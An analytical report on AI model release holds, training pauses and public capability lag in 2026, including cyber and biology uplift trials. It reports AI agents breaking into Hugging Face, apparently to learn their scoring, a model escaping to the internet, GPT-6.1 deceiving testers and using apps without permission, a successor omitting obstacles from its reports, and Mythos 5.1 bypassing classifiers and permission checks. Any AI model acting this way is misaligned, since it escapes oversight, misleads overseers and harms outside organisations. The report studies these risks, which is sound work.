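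Meta delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In September, Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while suggesting that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He had a reason to mention it, because voluntary delays make compulsory ones look less necessary. Measuring how long the public waited would require knowing when Meta had planned to launch.

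### Why a training pause is different

When a developer holds back a finished model, its staff can often still use it, which widens the gap in access between insiders and the public. A training pause makes both groups wait, because nobody can use the unfinished model properly yet. Customers notice nothing at first because existing products keep running, but the paused model arrives late. Its successors may be late too, since they need the same chips and sometimes help from earlier models. OpenAI, for example, gave other models a significant role in supervising Astra's training.

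OpenAI paused training twice. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted the large run it had put on hold. Some of the large runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so customers probably had to wait longer for GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2, but not for GPT-6, which they expected in September.

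OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Some of the burden continues after the pause, because monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If computing power limits the pace of research, ten weeks of monitored work now take about twelve, and the added time equals what OpenAI lost in the whole pause. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between kinds of work.

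OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time it also stopped internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its research systems, and engineers closed the escape routes the agents found. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access.

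OpenAI still launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, around the time the September pause began. It had presumably already finished them. The pause is more likely to have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out 47 days after training resumed.

Anthropic's pause, announced on 30 November, is longer, at a minimum of six weeks. If that period counts from the announcement, training can't start before 11 January 2027, and customers would only notice the effect some months later. The release could be delayed by less than six weeks, because staff can prepare data and build safeguards during the pause, and Anthropic may have more of the safety work done when training ends.

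Some people who fear losing control of AI consider such pauses too small to help. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that keeping humans in charge "will take more than a unilateral temporary pause", according to *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. He wants governments to stop the creation of superhuman, autonomous systems altogether. A developer that pauses alone gains time to secure its own systems, but it can't stop its rivals from training theirs.

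### Danger as advertising

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell also tells customers that the product is powerful. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post about the two holds in June, calls the publicity a coup for the AI industry because a once-forbidden model looks more valuable when it goes on sale. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier says Glasswing was "a fantastic PR move" for Anthropic and denies that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

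Schneier was probably wrong about the model, at least that spring. Anthropic's May update cites several outside testers, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks. His other complaint, that Anthropic expects people to trust it, is harder to answer. Anthropic has a good reason not to publish unpatched flaws, since attackers could exploit them, but outsiders then have to wait months to check its claims.

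If developers held back releases as advertising, they should have lost little compared with the attention they gained. Argon fits this fairly well. Google gave up at most 13 days of sales, and by the full launch it had more examples of real work to show customers.

Holding back Mythos cost more. Anthropic committed over $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to an article on longform.social, and it earned nothing from public sales of the model for two months. However, Anthropic may well have gained more than it lost. The credits probably cost it less than their face value, and they introduced the model to large organisations that might later pay for it. The hold also served as advertising, since other organisations spent those two months lobbying for access.

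OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is hard to explain as advertising. The company hoped to sell businesses a model that could do more work without supervision, but those businesses instead read that it had deceived its testers and used apps without permission. OpenAI also went without a major product update while competing with Anthropic for business customers. The training pauses don't look like an easy way to get publicity either, given how much OpenAI says they set back its research.

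Not everyone who would profit from the publicity seems to want it. Some Anthropic investors wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings of doom, according to a report by The Information that Axios cites, though another investor defended the warnings as credible. Even if the publicity made up for what Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos, the company may still have been right to withhold it, because the headlines would have been much the same whether or not the danger was real.

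## How far public access lags

The 2026 holds with known start and end dates lasted between 13 and 63 days. At the recent pace of AI progress, the shortest put the public about half a point behind, and the longest about two and a half points, on a scale where GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart. Developers held models back for far longer in total than the government did. Developers also have better models than the ones they sell, but evidence with known dates suggests that these models are months ahead of what the public can use. There is no good public evidence of a hidden superintelligence.

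### The holds of 2026

The table counts the days from the announcement of a hold or recall until anyone who signed up or paid could use the model or its replacement. It leaves out pauses in training because the developer had no finished model to release.

| Model | Announced or restricted | Generally available | Days | Who imposed the hold | Date without the hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 9 June, as Fable 5 | 63 | Anthropic | Unknown |
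| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June | 1 July | 19 | Commerce Department | Already on sale |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 12 June | Never; first partners regained it on 26 June | 14 or more, for partners | Commerce Department | Partners already had it |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August | Rollout began 3 September | 27 or more | OpenAI | Unknown |
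| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 13 October | 13 | Google | Unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Never; GPT-6.2 on 17 November | 17–47 after the planned launch | OpenAI | October, day unknown |
| A Muse model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Meta | Unknown |

Fable 5's 19 days are the only firm measure of a delay to the public, because customers already had the model and lost access to it. The hold probably delayed public access to GPT-5.6 and Argon by at most 13 days, since neither company is likely to have planned a full launch before the day it announced its model.

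It is hardest to guess when Anthropic would have released Mythos Preview if it had been less worried. The company had never formally planned to make that version generally available, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). It might have sold the model in April, or kept it as a research model and sold something else in June.

The two holds on public models that the government ordered or requested total 32 days. The developers' own holds total 120 to 150 days, about four times as many, even without Meta's. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI had its own doubts about GPT-5.6 and may have been more careful with Astra after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Even so, official secrecy does not account for most of the delay.

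### Converting days into capability

A delay matters more when models are improving quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models are tested on every benchmark, so Epoch uses models tested on several to estimate how hard each benchmark is, then infers each model's capability from its results. The units are arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. According to Globaia, a site that charts the index, Epoch anchors the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

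Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Measured from April 2024, the rise is about 15 points a year. At that rate, a 13-day hold would leave the public about 0.5 points behind, a 19-day hold about 0.8, and a two-month hold about 2.5.

This calculation assumes that progress is smooth, that no rival's model fills the gap, and that the general score reflects what users need. None of these assumptions is quite true of a single release. During the 19 days Fable 5 was offline, the public could still use GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7 to Fable 5's 162.5. The recall therefore lowered the best publicly available score by 0.8 points, which matches the formula's result only by coincidence.

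GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, so withholding it didn't lower the best public score. But users of the ordinary GPT-5.5, which scores 158.7, waited 13 days for a 2.4-point improvement.

These differences are smaller than the uncertainty about any one model's score. Epoch's 90% range for Fable 5, for example, is 159.3 to 165.8. The index is also a poor guide to particular skills. A security engineer who needed a model to find bugs could have lost much more than the 0.8-point difference suggests, while someone drafting letters probably lost nothing.

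### How far ahead was Mythos Preview?

Epoch's index has no score for Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated one with its own version of the index, but according to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, this version relies mostly on Anthropic's internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

Fable 5 is the nearest substitute for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was about as capable, it was 3.9 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model on 7 April. That is about three months of progress at the usual rate, and more than the 2.6 points that the formula gives for a 63-day hold. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, which cut the lead to 0.8 points after 16 days. Averaged over the hold, the best public model was about 1.6 points behind. Fable 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview and may be the better model, in which case the true gap was smaller.

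OpenAI's release also narrowed the gap in hacking ability. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. So for most of the time that Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview as too dangerous, the public could use GPT-5.5, which had also worried the testers, though with OpenAI's safeguards. The public therefore lost less from the hold than its length suggests, but the hold probably also gave less protection.

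### Did the public frontier slow down?

There is no sign of a slowdown in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 155.1 on 11 December 2025, and Fable 5 raised it to 162.5 on 9 June 2026. Over those 180 days, which include the entire Mythos hold, the record rose 7.4 points. That is a rate of 15 points a year, slightly faster than the trend since September 2024.

By 1 September, when Epoch downloaded its data, Fable 5 had held the record for 84 days, and the trend line had risen about 2.7 points above its score. Gaps of this size aren't unusual, though. After OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, 104 days passed before a Google model beat it, and nobody was blaming government holds then. The pause after Fable 5 ended soon after 1 September. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own index, scored GPT-6 Astra level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. If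 OpenAI would have released Astra in early August without its safety concerns, the hold accounts for nearly a month of the summer's pause.

Even an unbroken trend wouldn't prove that holds had no effect. If every developer started releasing every model 30 days late, the public frontier would shift 30 days later and then rise as fast as before. Only growing delays reduce the slope. If the typical hold grew from nothing to 60 days over a year, the public would receive 305 days' worth of progress in 365 days, or about 12.5 points instead of 15. With only about seven record-setting models a year, that difference would be hard to tell from chance.

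Faster research could also hide a delay. Epoch found that the trend sped up after the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without this ability had improved by only 6 points a year. If the developers' research sped up again in 2026, holds could have offset part of the gain, so that the public trend still looked normal.

The index misses some holds. Epoch dates GPT-5.6 from its public release on 9 July, so the preview counts as waiting time. But it dates Fable 5 from 9 June and doesn't record that customers couldn't use the model for most of the following three weeks.

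### Open-weight models as a ceiling

A hold can't delay public access indefinitely, because other developers eventually publish an equally capable model that anyone can download. In May, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. For example, Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July with a score of 157.3. OpenAI had passed that score with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 133 days earlier.

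If open models catch up in four months, a hold sets the public back by at most about 5 points at the average rate of progress, however long it lasts. After that, people could get the same ability from an open model, and the hold would no longer protect anyone because an attacker could download that model and remove its safeguards. The Mythos hold lasted about half of those four months.

By the summer, open models were also good enough for many customers to use instead of closed ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

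The upper estimate of the lag is higher for hacking. AISI estimated that open-weight models trail frontier models in cyber ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. On 16 October, Epoch AI reported a lag of six to seven months on its own cyber index (*Open-weight models*).

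AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. Its range for the lag implies that an open equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026. In June, Anthropic estimated that other companies' models of that class would arrive in December at the earliest. Epoch's October figure suggests that Anthropic was closer. The best open model by Epoch's measure, GLM-5.3, was out by August, so a lag of six or seven months probably makes it about as capable as the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

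The true ceiling may be higher than these estimates. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A developer can more easily train for a test it has seen. However, the analysis notes that some outside companies run open models badly, which could make the gap on private tests look larger than it is.

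A lag also measures how long open models took to match an older closed model, and matching today's best one could take longer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found in June that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months, with a score of 51 on Artificial Analysis' index. But Fable 5 scored 60, and no open model was close to that.

Holding back a closed model for a long time could slow the open-weight competitors that would otherwise make the hold pointless. Some open-weight developers improve their models by distilling better closed ones, which is hard to do when only vetted partners have access. This slowdown would be bad for people who want wide access and good for people who fear misuse, but nobody has measured how large it is.

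### Which better models are known to exist?

The companies themselves have disclosed several models that the public can't use.

| Unreleased model | Disclosed in 2026 | What is public about it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician | May | Epoch lists it as unreleased and gives no index score |
| A research version of Claude | 10 August | It improved a bound related to the Riemann hypothesis |
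| Anthropic's "Model 2" | 14 August | Staff use it heavily; Anthropic had no plan to release it |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September | OpenAI credits it with a proof about fluid flow and 722 manuscripts |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | OpenAI cancelled the launch after internal tests |

The most impressive evidence is in mathematics. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which affects how prime numbers are spread out. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that the research model failed to prove the hypothesis but raised the proven share of zeros that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians checked the argument, and Claude produced a version that a computer can verify.

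OpenAI went further in October, when it published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model. The same model had produced the company's claimed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. That proof appears correct to mathematicians, but they haven't fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. He published the proof as about 175,000 files of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that experts still had to confirm that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions. Alpöge didn't say which version of Claude he had used, but Axios later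 described it as unreleased. He announced the proof the week of Anthropic's stock-market debut and acknowledged that people might be cynical about the timing.

Even if all these proofs hold up, they don't show that the unreleased models are equally far ahead at everything else. A company can also use far more computing power on one famous problem than a customer would pay for. The public models are strong at math too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems.

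### How far ahead are the companies?

Disclosure dates show the minimum time by which public models lag internal ones. OpenAI had its mathematics model by September, and Axios still described it as unreleased on 24 November, so OpenAI has been ahead of its customers in that field for at least two months. The company also had a version of Astra at least 27 days before any customer did.

A released model's knowledge cutoff, the date of the latest material it learned from, limits how long the finished model could have existed before release. Astra's cutoff is April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so its maximum is five months. GPT-6.2 Astra's cutoff is 18 May, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a software directory listing, so its maximum is six months. The real figures are lower because OpenAI spent part of that time training the models.

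GPT-6.2 took four to eight weeks longer than GPT-6 to go from cutoff to release. Between the two models, OpenAI paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1, whose safety problems may explain the difference. Two models are too few to establish a trend.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) gives Anthropic's rough comparison, in which Model 2 shows a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks but a smaller jump than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos. If Fable 5 again stands in for Mythos, that earlier jump was 7.5 points, so Model 2 would be less than 7.5 points better than the models Anthropic had already released, or less than six months ahead at the average pace. Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to sell, so it isn't clear that the public was waiting for it.

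In the second half of 2026, the companies' best internal models were probably one to six months, or roughly 1 to 7.5 points, ahead of what the public could use. Most of this gap comes from the time a company always needs to test a model and prepare it for customers, not from a hold.

The top of that range is close to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, Axios reported on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that OpenAI and Anthropic have models "far more capable" than their public ones. Someone who moved overnight from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 might well describe the change that way. The sources are in a good position to know, and neither company seems to have denied the gap, but the accounts of the report give no test scores to show its size.

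The gap could grow. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, people inside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did that, the lag for its customers would grow daily until a competitor or an open-weight developer caught up. AI that speeds up AI research could also widen the gap, because a company can use it for its own research before anyone else has it. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public OpenAI model rated "High" for this ability, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

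### Could a superintelligence be hidden?

The companies' behaviour fits poorly with the idea that one of them already has a superintelligence. When Astra came out, it only tied Fable 5.1, a competitor's public model. OpenAI then cancelled GPT-6.1 because of how it behaved in tests, and released a successor that still left obstacles out of its reports. A company with a vastly better system could presumably have used it to fix these problems, and would have had a strong commercial reason to.

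Secrets of this kind also seem hard to keep. More than two dozen people talked to Axios about models that were apparently months ahead of those available to the public. A superintelligence would be a far bigger story, and a company hiding one would have to keep it from most of its staff or trust all of them to stay quiet.

But these arguments rely on an absence of evidence, so they can't exclude a recent breakthrough that only a few people know about. Knowledge cutoffs are evidence only about models that are released. Companies also choose which achievements to publish and may conceal others from their rivals. An extremely capable but narrow system, such as one built to break into computers, would be easier to hide than a general one and might not affect any public product.

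Government systems are even harder to assess. The executive order lets developers give officials a covered model up to 30 days before their trusted partners get it, a lead of about 1.2 points at the average pace. Agencies could also be using versions that have fewer safeguards or were trained on classified data. Such a system might be much better at intelligence work than anything on sale, but its general abilities would still depend on the company that built the underlying model.

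To train a better model from scratch, a government would need enormous numbers of chips and many of the researchers the companies are competing to hire, so a secret American or Chinese lead of several years is unlikely, but not impossible. The NSA's benchmark results could show how early officials see new models and how capable those models are, but the results are classified.

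## What tests and incidents show about the danger

The best models of 2026 can take over a small, undefended company network without human help once someone gives them access to it. The evidence on biological weapons is less clear, because the main laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and very few participants finished the work. The year's best-known break-ins came from AI agents that developers were training, testing or using themselves, so withholding those models from the public would not have prevented the break-ins.

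### A simulated attack on a company network

AISI tests models on a practice network called The Last Ones. The model has to carry out a 32-step attack across several machines, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time, so a model can do well on them and still fail this test because it can't link the steps together.

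Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack on The Last Ones, a practice network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In April it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A newer version that AISI received later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also completed Cooling Tower, a second practice network where the earlier version had got stuck, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold to the public, finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

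AISI made the task easier than a real attack. It told the models to attack and gave them access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. Nobody defended the network, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but did not conclude that it could attack well-defended ones.

The lack of alarms may matter most, because it lets an attacker keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. On a well-monitored network, the first failure may alert the defenders, who can then shut the attacker out before the second attempt.

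The tests understate the danger in another respect, because AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), when Mythos Preview was still improving. An attacker with more money could let it run longer.

AISI also estimates the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted its limit on tokens. With both models this close to a perfect score, the test can't show which is more dangerous.

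### When a public model matches a withheld one

The first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones equally often, which adds to the doubt about how much protection Anthropic's hold gave. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished it three more times, but with only ten attempts per model, chance alone would often produce that gap between equally good models. The newer version was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, so it may well have been the stronger attacker.

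A critic of the hold can conclude from the scores that it was pointless once GPT-5.5 went on sale, and a supporter can conclude that OpenAI should have waited too. The scores measure what a model can do on a practice network, but the two sides disagree about how much harm people would do with that ability.

Evaluators also often test a model with its safeguards off, so its scores may reflect abilities that customers can't get. Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the Mythos results show the underlying abilities, and the Fable results show what ordinary customers get. Results without safeguards show what could happen if thieves stole the weights or someone found a universal jailbreak, but they overstate what a criminal could do with an ordinary account.

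A tester judging a hold would therefore have to compare the new model and its launch safeguards with the best public model and its safeguards. Anthropic came close to this in June, when it tried the tasks from Amazon's jailbreak on other companies' models.

AISI reported in September that, in its tests with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its task without being told to. It did so more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

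### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). It was still unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the physical work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a randomised trial to find out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results. (LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

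The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

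Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). Almost everyone had expected more successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 47 experts in biosecurity and virology. The forecasts averaged 27% with AI and 12% without.

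So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled a beginner's chance of finishing, nine or ten people in the AI group would have finished instead of about five. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large. Their result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. It is good evidence against a tenfold effect, but even a doubling would matter for a weapon that could kill very many people.

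AI seemed to help somewhat on easier measures. Of the people who had it, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those who didn't, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The people with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

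The reasons participants struggled help predict what better models would do. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the techniques. But the models also often gave bad advice. Joe Torres, who helped run the trial, said they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the think tank RAND read the participants' chats and also found frequent mistakes, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. A more accurate model could give better advice, though it might not help much with clumsy lab technique.

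The trial is a poor guide to the models of 2026 because participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Fable 5 scores 12.5 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that frontier models could do, partly because developers can connect models to tools that automate laboratory work. But participants also had it easier in some ways than a real attacker would, because the researchers switched off the safety classifiers, supplied the laboratory and materials, and simplified some of the tasks.

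### Newer trials, mostly on paper

AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On a virology test, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models by themselves 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Beginners evidently didn't know what to ask or which answers to trust. Their inexperience gives the public some protection, but less as people get used to the tools and AI agents do more of the work without being prompted.

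AISI went beyond computer tests by checking in a real laboratory whether protocols written by non-experts were feasible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus. A protocol is only a set of instructions, so this doesn't show that the same people could carry it out.

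*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the newer trials, which came from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in July 2026. In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only the internet, another had an unreleased AI model, and a third wrote plans without AI and improved them with AI the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

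The model gave what the researchers call material uplift only for radiological weapons, and the effect was smallest for biological ones. For the biological plans written with AI, the experts put the average chance of delivering a weapon at 7% and of causing mass casualties at 2.6%. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and the model no longer crossed the threshold when the company repeated the test.

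But Amazon set a strict standard for material uplift, requiring the AI to improve both new plans and revised ones by a statistically significant margin and by at least 10% of the grading scale. A model that greatly helped people write new plans but didn't help them revise plans would count as giving no material uplift. The grades are also predictions, because nobody carried out the plans.

Gupta's team and Zhang's team may both be right, because much better answers don't necessarily make an attack much more likely to succeed. A small improvement across a whole project can be more dangerous than an impressive score on one part of it. Suppose an attack has five steps and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each. He succeeds overall about 3% of the time. An AI that makes one step certain raises this to only about 6%, while an AI that raises his chance on every step to 70% raises it to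 about 17%.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes the laboratory evidence as mixed and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also cites tests in which AI agents beat the median expert at designing DNA fragments and at laboratory automation. If machines take over more of the physical work, beginners' lack of laboratory skill will matter less.

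None of these trials fits easily into a release schedule. Active Site's laboratory work lasted eight weeks, nearly as long as the whole Mythos hold, and the results came out six months after it ended. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends a new trial every six months, separate from companies' launches. (RCT stands for randomised controlled trial.)

Developers therefore use quicker tests before a launch. In November, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either the company's new model, Beam, or Kimi K3. Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison because anyone can already download it, so the results show how much help Beam would add. This trial, too, involved no laboratory work, but Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable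 models.

### What Anthropic says about biology

Anthropic considers its best models dangerous in biology without safeguards. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of its next threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon.

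In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the same judgment "much less clear" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help a well-resourced group. Trials with beginners are of little use for assessing that danger, because such a group can hire people with laboratory experience, who would probably notice more of the model's mistakes and ask better questions.

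Mythos Preview also improved participants' work in Anthropic's own trials, but not enough for them to succeed. *Section 2*, an online summary of the model's system card, describes a virology trial in which participants wrote protocols with AI. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, on catastrophic scenarios, no plan was both likely to succeed and much better because of the AI.

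MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 found that Anthropic's conclusion about new weapons depends mostly on tests with people in which the model lacked strategic judgment and expert-level ideas. Outsiders will find it hard to repeat such tests or to say how much judgment would make a model dangerous.

Anthropic nevertheless sells Fable 5.1, which has the same weights as Mythos 5.1, to the public, relying on the biology safeguards to make this acceptable. If the safeguards work, Anthropic's findings about the underlying model justify blocking some answers but not withholding the whole product. The findings would have been a good reason to delay the release if someone finds a universal jailbreak.

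### The break-ins of 2026

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation, without any criminal asking them to. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation would score them. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests. Meta and Google also had intrusions during tests, and another incident involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

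These incidents happened while developers were training models, testing them or using agents in their own work. OpenAI had not released the model behind the Hugging Face breach, so delaying its launch would not have prevented the breach. A delay might even make such incidents more likely if the company uses the time to run more agents on the unreleased model.

The developers' responses also mostly concerned their own systems. OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses and tighter controls on research. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". It said the incidents had made it less certain.

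People who favour restricting public access can reasonably argue that the break-ins support holding back a model with these abilities until its safeguards are strong enough, even though the break-ins began inside the companies. The agents broke into real organisations, which is stronger evidence of hacking ability than success on a practice network that nobody defends. If a model can do this by accident, a criminal who obtained it could use it to do the same deliberately.

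Wider release could also lead to more unauthorised actions. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, and a few in which it started other agents with those checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, or fewer than 100 per million. The model was trying to complete users' tasks, and Anthropic found no openly malicious actions. But customers may give agents access to payment systems or medical records and watch them less closely than Anthropic does.

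This argument is about scale and doesn't mean that every public agent is as dangerous as those that attacked Hugging Face. An agent in a security test has instructions to hack and may run without the safeguards of a public product. Most customers don't ask an agent to hack, and the software they use can limit what it can do. The incidents don't show how often an ordinary customer's agent would break into anything.

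### Which restrictions help against which danger

Misuse means that a model helps someone who wants to do harm, while unauthorised action means that a model does something harmful that nobody asked for, even when its user is honest. Hacking skill can make both worse, but different restrictions help against each.

| Restriction | Effect on misuse by outsiders | Effect on unauthorised action by models |
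|---|---|---|
| Withholding a model from the public | Strong until an equally capable model is available elsewhere | None during training and testing; keeps customers from running agents on the model |
| Trusted access | Depends on how well the developer vets users | Reduces the number of agents outside the company |
| Safety classifiers | Strong unless someone finds a good jailbreak | Limited, especially if testers switch them off |
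| Isolated training and test systems | Little | Strong, if the isolation works |
| Close monitoring and narrow permissions for agents | Can catch abusive customers | Strong, both inside the company and among customers |
| A pause in training | Delays the next model | Prevents incidents in training, but agents based on finished models can keep running |

The Hugging Face breach is therefore a reason to delay a launch only if customers would misuse the same abilities, or if their agents would also get out of control. Both are plausible, but the most direct remedy for the breach itself is to isolate test systems better. That doesn't require customers to wait for a finished model, though it may slow the development of the next one.

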